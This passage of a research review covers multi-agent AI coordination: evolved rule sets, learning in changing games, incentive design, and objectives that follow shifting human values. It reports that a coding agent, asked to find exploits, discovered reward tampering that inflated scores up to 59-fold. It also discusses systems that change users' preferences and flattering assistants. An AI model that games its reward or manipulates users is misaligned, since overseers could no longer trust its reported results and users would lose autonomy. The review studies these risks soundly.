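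The improvements over the starting design are probably overstated. Gallego calls that design deliberately weak, and it scored 1.93 points with Gemini, compared with the 2.75 in his earlier study. The scores also come from the same random seeds used to choose which edits to keep, so they aren't an independent test. This matters because one design had a worst-off total of 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another. The coding agent responded by increasing the number of seeds from five to twelve.

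These agents are also less independent than most in this report. A single program sees the whole game and controls all of them, which, as Gallego acknowledges, turns the social dilemma into a scheduling problem. If the agents had different owners, an owner could install a program that skipped their agent's cleaning shifts.

### Discovered or prescribed?

The February study concludes that cooperative norms can be discovered rather than prescribed. Gallego's experiment gives better evidence for this. The coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the same instructions in every run apart from the game and the objective. The instructions suggested assigning roles but didn't mention taking turns. The agent wrote an explicit fairness mechanism into the policy writer's prompt in all four Clean Up runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent, and in none of the four that aimed for the highest total.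 Three of these mechanisms were rotations. In the fourth, all the agents cleaned together whenever the river got too dirty. The search therefore found the means to an objective that Gallego had chosen. However, taking turns at an unpleasant job is a familiar idea, and the coding agent prescribed it to the policy writer, including the formula.

In Constitutional Evolution, the designers supplied more of the answer in advance. The prompt for revising a constitution includes questions about whether its rules are specific enough, whether their priority order is optimal and whether agents are wasting turns. The paper then presents specific rules, strict priorities and fewer wasted turns as discoveries of the search.

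In a follow-up study, *Internal vs. External*, three of the same researchers (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) evolved rules for a version of the public-goods game. Six agents each receive 10 tokens a round, and the pool of contributions grows by half before they share it. The prompt for the model revising the rules stated that full contribution is best for the group, and the top evolved rule is to contribute all 10 tokens.

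Designers also choose the score, and the follow-up shows how easily a score can reward a bad outcome. In one experiment, the grid game ran for 80 turns instead of 40. The Overseer still removed one agent every ten turns, so all six were gone by turn 60. The evolved constitution still scored 0.458, the best result in that game, because a high $P$ made up for having no survivors.

A search can also exploit flaws in the simulator. In his earlier study, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it found five ways to tamper with the game from inside the program it was writing. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures, so a designer who checked only those figures would have thought the program was very successful. He found no such tampering in ordinary runs, or in the final designs from the 12 main runs of the May system. However, those 12 runs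 tested only about 100 designs in total, and a longer search would have more chances to find a flaw.

The word "norm" is also questionable. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes explicit rules from social norms, which are unwritten and depend on shared expectations, so a population can adjust them through ordinary interaction. By that definition, Constitutional Evolution discovers rules rather than norms, because the agents receive them from outside and can't change them.

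### Reading the rules and moving them elsewhere

Because the rules are written down, a person can check them before any agent follows them. For example, the full text of the evolved rule against attacking includes the statement "minimizing conflict protects score". A reader can see that the rule permits retaliation and that the reason given is the score, not the harm to other agents. Gallego's rotation is just as easy to check, because an owner could work out from the formula how often their agent would have to clean.

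Written rules also help agents that join later. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can work out a group's norm and follow it while completing a task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the norm and completed the task 44.0% of the time when it had to infer the norm, and 90.7% of the time when the experimenters stated it.

But a clear rule can still be wrong for a new situation. Niranjani and colleagues tested this by changing the number that multiplies the pool in the public-goods game. They kept the constitution that had evolved at 1.5, and compared it with no constitution and with rules that the agents proposed and voted on every ten rounds. The table gives average scores over ten runs:

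| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier was 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. If everyone obeys them, each agent turns 10 tokens into 7.5 every round. The evolved rules' own score barely changed because the study measures productivity against what full contribution would earn. The voting agents knew the current multiplier and could propose rules to suit it.

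The differences between the scores in the middle row are puzzling. With a multiplier of 1, contributions only move tokens from one agent to another, so no contribution rule should change the average wealth. The study doesn't explain the differences.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' success to punishment. One evolved rule tells agents to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than 10, which takes 3 from the target. With a multiplier of 1.5, an agent that contributes nothing while the others give everything earns 22.5 instead of the 15 it would earn by contributing fully, so three punishers would make that unprofitable. None of the 30 groups that voted on their own rules, across the study's three games, proposed a similar rule. But the reported conflict score, which counts the tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every public-goods run. The threat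 may have worked without anyone carrying it out, or the agents may just have obeyed the rule to contribute. Running the same constitution without the punishment rule would help show which explanation is right.

The 80-turn grid game may be a second, milder test of transfer, because its seven rules look like the old constitution reused. They have the same names as the February rules and nearly the same wording. Although agents could now send a message and act in the same turn, the rules still beat those the agents voted for, by 0.458 to 0.319. In a trading game, where the best offer depends on what each trader privately needs, neither evolved nor voted rules made a significant difference.

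Niranjani and colleagues recommend evolved rules for stable settings with a clear social dilemma, and voting where incentives may change. They also suggest evolving a constitution first and then letting the agents amend it by vote, but they haven't tested this. The agents might vote to drop the punishment rule, since none of the voting groups proposed one.

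## Following objectives that change during operation

The rules that Niranjani and colleagues evolved for the public-goods game could not adapt, so they went from best to worst when the multiplier changed. A designer's objective can also change during operation. A city may care more about emissions on days with bad air, and a delivery fleet gets new orders every few minutes. The agents need time to adjust to each change.

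An invented example, not taken from any study, shows what determines the delay. At every step, a system closes a fraction $k$ of the gap to its target, and the target then moves on by $v$. If $e_t$ is the gap before step $t$, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + v.$$

The gap settles at $v/k$. With $v = 0.02$ and $k = 0.1$, the system trails the target by 0.2 for as long as the target keeps moving. A larger $k$ shortens the lag, but it also makes the system react more to errors in its readings of the target. If those errors are random with variance $s^2$, the system's own position has a variance of $k s^2/(2-k)$. With $s^2 = 1$, the trade-off looks like this:

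| k | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best constant step size $k$ here is about 0.11. Many learning algorithms instead shrink their step size over time. With $k = 1/t$, the system averages all its past readings, which is ideal for a fixed target because the noise cancels out. But after 1,000 steps, the system would trail this moving target by about 10.

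### Regret when the game changes

A new objective usually reaches the agents as new rewards, so they are playing a different game from before. The usual no-regret guarantee then means little, because it compares an agent with the best *fixed* strategy. Suppose route A is 10 minutes faster for 50 days, and route B is 10 minutes faster for the next 50. A driver who always takes A has no regret at the end, since always taking B would have been no better. *Dynamic regret* compares the driver with the best choice in each round:

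$$\text{DynReg}_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{a_i'} u_{i,t}(a_i', a_{-i,t}) - u_{i,t}(a_{i,t}, a_{-i,t})\Big],$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s payoff function in round $t$. The driver's dynamic regret is 500 minutes.

No agent can keep its dynamic regret low if payoffs change arbitrarily, because an adversary can make each choice a bad one. According to *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), agents can keep it low when the best choices change slowly enough, by restarting their learning at suitable times. Restarting discards experience from earlier payoffs that no longer apply.

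Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games*, study how closely a group of learners can follow a moving equilibrium. They assume that each game has a single equilibrium and that the agents' payoff gradients pull them towards it more strongly the further away they are. Let $V(T)$ be the total distance the equilibrium moves in $T$ rounds. If the agents tune their step sizes to $V(T)$, their average squared distance from the equilibrium is of order $(V(T)/T)^{1/3}$. If the equilibrium moves 1,000 units in a million rounds, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. The error goes to zero only if the equilibrium moves more and more slowly. If it moves at a steady speed, the agents may keep trailing behind it, as in the example above.

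The distance that equilibria move can exaggerate how much a change in the game matters. If two routes take 50 and 50.1 minutes, a change of 0.2 minutes can reverse which is better, but a driver who ignores it loses almost nothing. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) therefore allow approximate equilibria when measuring how much a sequence of games varies. They construct sequences of $T$ games in which the exact equilibria move by at least $T/2$ in total, while their measure is as close to zero as one likes.

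Their result for potential games is useful to a designer who pays difference rewards, because $G$ is then the potential. Suppose every agent follows its payoff gradient with small enough steps. Let $\text{gap}_t$ be the most any agent could gain in round $t$ by switching alone. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{gap}_t^2 \le C\Big(G_{\max} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_z\,[\,G_t(z) - G_{t+1}(z)\,]\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value $G$ can take. If $G$ lies between −1 and 1 and the designer replaces it ten times in 10,000 rounds, the average squared gap is at most about 0.002 times the constant. With 1,000 replacements, the bound rises to 0.2 and says little. The agents can also follow the changes closely and still be at a poor equilibrium, like the pair that kept its old communication protocol.

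In general games, no efficient algorithm can keep every agent's dynamic regret low, even if the game never changes. If one could, then in some round no agent would have much to gain by switching strategies, so the algorithm would have found an approximate Nash equilibrium. Finding one is believed to be too hard to do efficiently in the worst case.

### When agents and incentives chase each other

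A designer who adjusts payments changes the agents' game, even if the objective stays the same. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* explains that a learner can follow an environment that changes slowly compared with how fast the learner adapts, but the behaviour becomes hard to predict when the two speeds are close.

The agent that cleaned a river for an hourly price shows how this happens. It learns with a step size of 0.1, the designer wants three hours, and the right price is 4. After every step, the designer now raises the price by $\beta$ for each hour the agent falls short, and lowers it in the same way if the agent does too much:

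$$p' = p + \beta\,(3 - x).$$

Starting from one hour and no payment, the result depends on $\beta$:

| β | Path to three hours | Steps until the agent stays within 0.1 hours | Lag if the target rises by 0.02 hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No overshoot | 588 | 4 hours |
| 0.1 | No overshoot | 46 | 0.4 hours |
| 1 | Overshoots to 4.2 hours | 53 | 0.04 hours |
| 2 | Swings between about 1 and 5 hours | Never | – |

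With $\beta = 1$, the price keeps rising while the agent is still catching up, reaching a peak of 8.7. A price that adjusts more slowly avoids the overshoot but falls further behind a moving target. The incentives therefore have to change slowly compared with the agents' learning and quickly compared with the objective. If the objective moves almost as fast as the agents learn, no rate of adjustment can meet both conditions.

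The price rule is the one-agent case of the method in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The designer sets a rate for each agent, charges or pays the agent at that rate in proportion to its action, and adjusts the rates along the slope of the global objective. Unlike MetaGrad, the method needs only the agents' current actions, not their parameters or learning steps. It works because a higher charge on an action reduces that action overall, whatever the agents' private costs are. The proof requires games similar to those of Duvocelle and colleagues, a range of safe incentives that the designer knows in advance, and incentives that change more and more slowly relative to the agents.

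In a simulation with two agents, the incentives were distorted when the speeds were too similar and delayed when the speeds were too different. But in the proof, both step sizes also shrink towards zero. That suits a fixed objective, but the system would fall behind a moving one, as it did with $k = 1/t$.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) sets each agent's price from its *externality*, the marginal cost of its action to the whole system minus the marginal cost to itself. At each update, the price moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the current externality, just as the system in the first example moved towards its target. If a new objective doubles the externality and the agents' behaviour stays the same, a price with $\beta = 0.1$ covers 90% of the difference in 22 updates. The operator has to know the agents' marginal costs at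 their current actions. Maheshwari and colleagues also give a practical reason for slow updates, that frequent changes discourage people from taking part.

*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) points out that changing incentives slowly can't help if the agents would not settle under a fixed incentive. The drivers who all switched routes every morning would keep doing so under a constant toll on both routes. The slower side is also not always better off. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), the relative speed of updates determines whether a decision-maker or the people it judges effectively move first, and in some problems both sides do better when the decision-maker follows.

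### Objectives that bid for control

A delivery fleet's objectives change abruptly, because each order adds a goal that disappears on delivery. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives each such goal its own selfish policy. The policies share one robot, so they bid for control of it.

At each auction, every policy proposes an action and bids a whole number between 0 and a fixed maximum. The highest bidder controls the robot for a set number of steps, and ties are broken at random. During training, a bid of $b_i$ costs the policy $\rho b_i$:

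$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} R_i - \rho\, b_i & \text{if policy } i \text{ has to pay for its bid,} \\ R_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for its own goal. Under one rule only the winner pays, and under the other every bidder does. When a goal appears, the system starts another copy of the policy, and when the goal vanishes, it removes that copy.

The main test is Cat Feeder, in which a robot on a 30 × 30 grid takes food to moving cats. A cat's policy gains 50 points when the cat is fed and loses 50 if a request expires after 200 steps. Policies bid up to 6 for control of the robot, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit bid, and the winner controls it for five steps. All the policies share one neural network, trained on their combined experience with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Part of the network condenses any number of competing goals into a fixed-size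 summary, so the policies can face more rivals than they did in training.

In the second test, the Atari game Assault, each enemy ship is a goal. Shabadi and Mallik compared the auction with a single PPO policy for all the goals and with deep W-learning, which trains one policy per goal and a second network to predict how urgently each needs control. The Cat Feeder score is requests served minus requests expired, and all figures are averages over five runs:

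| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 79.5 | 668 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 51.2 | 664 |
| Single policy, best version | 22.2 | 430 |
| Deep W-learning | −2.3 | 311 |

The best single policy in Cat Feeder had an extra reward for approaching the nearest cat; without that reward, it scored −48.8. The single policy also lacked the summary network, but the auction without that network still scored 58.4 when only the winner paid and 48.8 when all bidders paid, although the latter score varied widely between runs. Deep W-learning had only 50 million training steps in Cat Feeder, against about 419 million for the other methods, so its low score there is weaker evidence.

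In Assault, the policies usually bid 0, so chance decided which one took control. The advantage probably comes from training a separate policy for each ship, not from the auction. Bidding mattered more in Cat Feeder, where requests expire. Without a penalty for bidding, all the policies bid too high and the score fell, while a very large penalty discouraged them from bidding. The policies trained with seven cats (eight, according to the paper's appendix) still performed well with up to 14.

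All the goals must be of one kind, such as reaching a moving target. Adding a new cat requires no further training, but adding a new kind of goal, such as keeping away from a staircase, probably would. Shabadi and Mallik warn that policies trained against one kind of rival may fail against another. They add that ties should normally be resolved in favour of a safety goal, which their random tie-breaking rule doesn't ensure.

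It is also unclear how well the method would work with many physical agents, since the competing policies all share one body. A fleet could hold a separate auction for each van. But if the policy for an urgent parcel bids 6 for each of two vans and the policy for another parcel bids 3, both vans go to the urgent parcel. The policies would have to learn to lower their bids once a van was on its way, and the vans could still block each other at a door. Policies that saw only their own goals scored 69.7 in Cat Feeder when all policies paid and 67.2 when only the winner paid, an encouraging sign that a fleet might not need to share everything.

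If the goals had different owners, an owner could install a policy that always bids 6 and take control without penalty, because the charge for bids shapes the policies only during training. Real payments would discourage this, but would also favour goals with richer owners.

### Retraining, re-weighting and separate policies

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt only through their context. Counting that approach, a designer has four ways to respond to a new objective:

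| Response | Speed | Cost | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the agents | Slowest | A new training run, about 419 million steps for Cat Feeder | New training can overwrite them |
| Re-weight existing rewards | New weights apply at once, but the agents then have to learn | Finding the weights and adapting to them | Agents can lose them as they adapt |
| Add or remove a policy | By the next auction | Running one more copy, after training for the whole family | Kept, because the network doesn't change |
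| Change the context | By the next decision | Space in the context | Kept, but old evidence can mislead |

Re-weighting existing rewards, for example with Kwon and colleagues' sharing matrix, can reach only goals that some mixture of those rewards supports. Changing rewards mid-run can also temporarily lower performance, as it did when Wolpert and colleagues regrouped their agents. Separate policies avoid both problems for the family of goals they cover, and retraining is the most general option when a goal is entirely new.

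Forgetting sometimes helps an agent. Run and Ding point out that old experience can mislead an agent after a change, but can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. A city that switches between two objectives every week should therefore save the agents it trained for each, but if it permanently closes a road, it should make its agents forget that road.

Run and Ding also recommend measuring how quickly agents recover after each change, because an average score can hide slow recovery. Suppose the objective changes every 1,000 steps. One agent scores zero for the first 100 steps after each change and then performs perfectly. Another always scores 10% below the best possible. Both average 90%. If the objective changes every 200 steps instead, the first agent's average falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%.

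## Objectives that follow changing human values

Human values change without a clear signal, unlike a delivery fleet's objective, which changes when a new order arrives. If a designer wants the global objective $G$ to express what people care about, somebody has to notice when their values change and revise $G$. The system itself may have helped cause the change.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often treat alignment as something developers do once, by fitting a system to a set of people, and then maintain. Carichon and colleagues want researchers to treat it as a dynamic and social process instead, because agents learn from each other and people's preferences take shape through interaction. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid after an earthquake.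 The charity wants to distribute aid by need, each government would put its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a plan that delivers everything on time but sends the aid to the wrong people. Carichon and colleagues would call an agent aligned only if it helped with the joint task without overriding users' differing values or harming human well-being.

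Most of the paper's evidence comes from research on people. It warns that groups of agents could defer to confident members, move towards more extreme views and lose track of who is responsible, as human groups do. Its clearest example with AI agents is a study in which pricing programs built on language models arrived at prices above the competitive level on their own. The paper recommends joint research, new tests and clearer accountability, but does not specify who should revise an objective or how often.

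Testing a revisable objective requires a setting in which values change. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) criticise most multi-agent simulations for fixing the tasks, environment and measures of success in advance. They call for simulations in which agents, norms and environments change one another over long periods, and they welcome unpredictable results. Researchers could then watch an objective become outdated as values change. But if the measure of success also changes, it becomes hard to tell whether a simulated society has improved or only lowered its standards. Chen and colleagues list evaluating unexpected behaviour as a hurdle.

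### People and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations instead of language models. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point $V$ in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for the local community. The assistant keeps a record $M$ of those values. The environment $E$ is the set of values that would currently serve the person best. It drifts a little at every step and sometimes jumps, as it might after a technological breakthrough. The person and the assistant then change as follows:

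$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \underbrace{w_s(\bar V_t - V_t)}_{\text{neighbours}} + \underbrace{\alpha(M_t - V_t)}_{\text{assistant}} + \underbrace{w_\ell(E_t - V_t)}_{\text{experience}} + \text{noise},$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t).$$

Here $\bar V_t$ is the average of the values of the person's neighbours in a social network, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the assistant updates its record. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ the *alignment strength*. It sets how strongly the assistant draws the person towards its record, an average of the person's past values.

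Suppose that $V = 0.5$, $M = 0.3$ and $E = 1$ in one dimension, with no neighbours or noise. With the study's default settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w_\ell = 0.05$, experience moves the person 0.025 toward $E$ and the assistant moves them 0.02 away from it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the assistant's pull grows to 0.1, and the person moves away from $E$ overall.

If the environment moves at a steady speed $v$, the person ends up trailing it by

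$$\frac{v}{w_\ell}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big),$$

while the assistant's record trails the person by $v/\lambda$. The table uses the default drift of 0.002 per step. Its last column, which follows from the same equations, shows how long the distance from $E$ takes to halve after a single jump, once the first few steps of adjustment are over.

| α | λ | Distance from person to E | Distance from person to record | Steps to halve the distance after a jump |
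|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 28 |

People in the model use their assistants less when the record no longer matches their values. But the mismatch is the same in the first three rows, so people use the assistant 99.8% of the time whether they trail the environment by 0.04 or 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the mismatch.

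The simulations agree with the formulas. As $\alpha$ rises, people score worse on a measure of how well their values and their assistants' records fit the environment, and they recover more slowly from jumps. In one run, the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30. People with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, but those with $\alpha = 0.5$ were still far behind when the run ended at step 150. The study describes the second group as trapped, but its stability proof shows that the gap left by a single jump always closes eventually, so they are only recovering slowly. With the default settings and no noise or drift, the equations give a remaining gap at step 150 of about 0.09 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.55 for $\alpha = 0.5$.

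If everyone faces the same environment, neighbours don't affect how the average person's values change, though they can help by averaging out individual mistakes. Neighbours matter more when groups need different values. Suppose two connected groups would do best at +1 and −1. With the default settings, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. With much stronger social influence, both would end up near 0.

In an extended version of the model, the environment also moves towards people's average values, as institutions do when they respond to public opinion. When people's values change slowly, their institutions also change more slowly. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society moves at half the speed of outside pressures when assistants have no influence, a third when $\alpha = 0.1$, and a seventh when $\alpha = 0.5$.

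Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong, unchanging alignment to past preferences can hold back value change. They prove that in a steadily drifting environment, increasing $\alpha$ always increases the total error. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the record contains only the person's own past and that moving towards $E$ always counts as an improvement. They concede that their use of "alignment strength" is unusual and that $\alpha$ could be seen as a kind of influence. In their model, an assistant carries out individual requests faithfully whatever $\alpha$ is. One that did so without affecting its user's opinions would have an $\alpha$ of 0 and wouldn't hold back changes in the user's values.

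They propose reducing $\alpha$ whenever a person is far from $E$, and updating the record faster at the same time so that it doesn't pull the person back later. This worked in simulation, but the assistant had to know $E$, which means knowing what people ought to value. They acknowledge that a real system would need some proxy for $E$. They also acknowledge that social change can be harmful, for example when it erodes human rights, and that ties to older values might then protect people.

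Updating the record quickly as the person changes is a possible remedy that doesn't require knowing $E$ (last row of the table). However, an objective that closely follows people also follows any change the system causes in them.

### When the system can move the target

Suppose a city scores its agents by how satisfied residents are with their commutes. The agents can raise the score by shortening the commutes or by persuading residents that long commutes are fine. A difference reward wouldn't prevent the second method, since it credits an agent for any increase in $G$ it causes, by either method. Language models can be persuasive enough for this to matter. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

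Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for moving between states and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$:

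$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. Let doing nothing be worth 0 in both states.

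Bob starts in his natural state, and the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps. By his judgement at each moment, the total is −100 + 900 = 800. By his original judgement it is −1,000, and by his final judgement it is +1,000. Doing nothing scores 0 on all three, so the best policy depends on which Bob the designer listens to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Weakness |
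|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Influences him | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Locks in whatever he first wanted |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Nothing | Can't help him to improve on them |
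| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob's now, ignoring the future | Nothing | Can favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them, and none may prefer inaction | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

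Several of these objectives leave Bob alone only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, even if he later happens to change his mind. Asking him again may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system retrained on his new answers may learn that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Holding the objective fixed doesn't always remove the incentive to change people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he becomes someone who hates being a poet. The system then keeps him at it because his original self would have wanted that.

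The designer also cannot find the right objective by studying the rewards more closely. If the example involved exercise, which Bob dislikes at first and comes to enjoy, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the system to influence him, even though every reward would be the same. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers another approach, which weighs a person's past, present and future selves together. If Bob's initial and final selves get equal weight, influencing him and leaving him alone both score 0, so the decision depends entirely on the weights.

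Some existing training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, and language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers come close to final reward. A shorter planning horizon helps in Bob's case, because the system gains from influencing him only from the third step, but it strengthens the incentive to use clickbait. The examples are small and hand-made, with one person and one system, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

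### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system people use for long will change what they want, and propose rules for how it may do so. They divide a person's preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it may not cause too much conflict between these layers.
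- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it may not, on average, add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

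Looking back, the influenced Bob would be content, and his new preferences might fit together perfectly well, so the first two constraints might not protect him. Epistemic integrity would, if the conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs. But a system that changed only his tastes, for example by getting him used to very short videos, could satisfy that constraint too. Bounded influence would then have to protect him. It requires

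$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline. There is also a limit on the total over time. This formula compares averages, which leaves a gap. If Bob's natural state counts as 0, his influenced state as 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy could turn one person in ten into a complete conspiracy theorist and still pass, as long as the total limit allowed it. A limit on how far each individual may change would be stricter.

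Kanwal and Tran sketch an approach but report no experiments. They deliberately leave open how to measure distances, how much change to tolerate and which baseline to use. A tutoring system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They note that for somebody with an addiction, using no intervention as the baseline would protect the addiction.

### Reasons to keep the objective fixed

A fixed, written objective makes it easier to hold an operator to account. If $G$ follows people's current views, the operator can defend almost any outcome by showing that people have come to accept it. Carichon and colleagues stress that responsibility is already hard to trace among many agents that each act partly on their own. If the objective changes, an investigator also has to work out what the agents were supposed to be doing at the time.

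A moving objective is also easier to capture, because anybody who can change the values it follows can change the objective. A company could try this through its own agents, and a small group could do it through well-connected people. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, tying 10% of people to outdated records makes a randomly connected society about 10% worse at following its environment. The damage is much greater if the people with outdated records are the few who have most of the connections.

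A fixed reference also makes gradual change visible. In the model, someone who compared people only with their assistants would always find a gap of 0.02 and wouldn't notice that both had fallen far behind. Comparing people's current values with an objective written down years earlier would show how far those values had moved. The comparison couldn't show whether the change was progress, but people could then debate that question.

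Fixed objectives also have a drawback, because a system that serves one influences people in its favour. Tomašev and colleagues add a developer's fixed values to the assistants and again consider two groups that would do best at +1 and −1. If the developer's values are at 0 and pull on the assistants' records as strongly as the users' own values do, the groups end up at +1/2 and −1/2 under the default settings, even if they never meet.

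### Limits, reviews and votes

A designer can fix some rules, such as one against deceiving people, and leave the goal they constrain open to revision. Fixed limits have the best experimental support, but only for software. In Heng's experiment, a program that counted command runs kept three agents within their budget in every trial. No program can count changes in a person's values as reliably, and neither Carroll and colleagues nor Kanwal and Tran used real people to test their limits on influence.

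The evidence here for goals that follow values continuously comes only from simulations. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people recovered from jumps sooner when the assistants updated their records faster, even though the assistants didn't know $E$. But the assistants could only pull people back towards their past values, so the simulations don't test a system that gains by moving people's values somewhere new. Scheduled review is more cautious, since it gives everybody a known objective between revisions and time to object to the next one, but none of these studies tests it on human values. As with retraining, Bob may be consulted only after the system has changed him. Reviewers could partly correct for this by also asking people who hadn't used the system. Their views would be a rough guide to what everyone would have thought without it, though many of them would have friends who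 used it.

In the nearest test of regular collective revision, by Niranjani and colleagues, language-model agents voted on their rules every ten rounds. Voting did better than the fixed, evolved rules once contributing had become wasteful, but worse under the conditions in which those rules had evolved. The experimenters kept the score fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when voters can redefine success as well as revise their rules.

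The Collective Constitutional AI project (2024), which used public deliberation to choose principles for a language model, provides some evidence from people as well. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. The project tested the choice of principles, but not how people would revise them after years of using the model.
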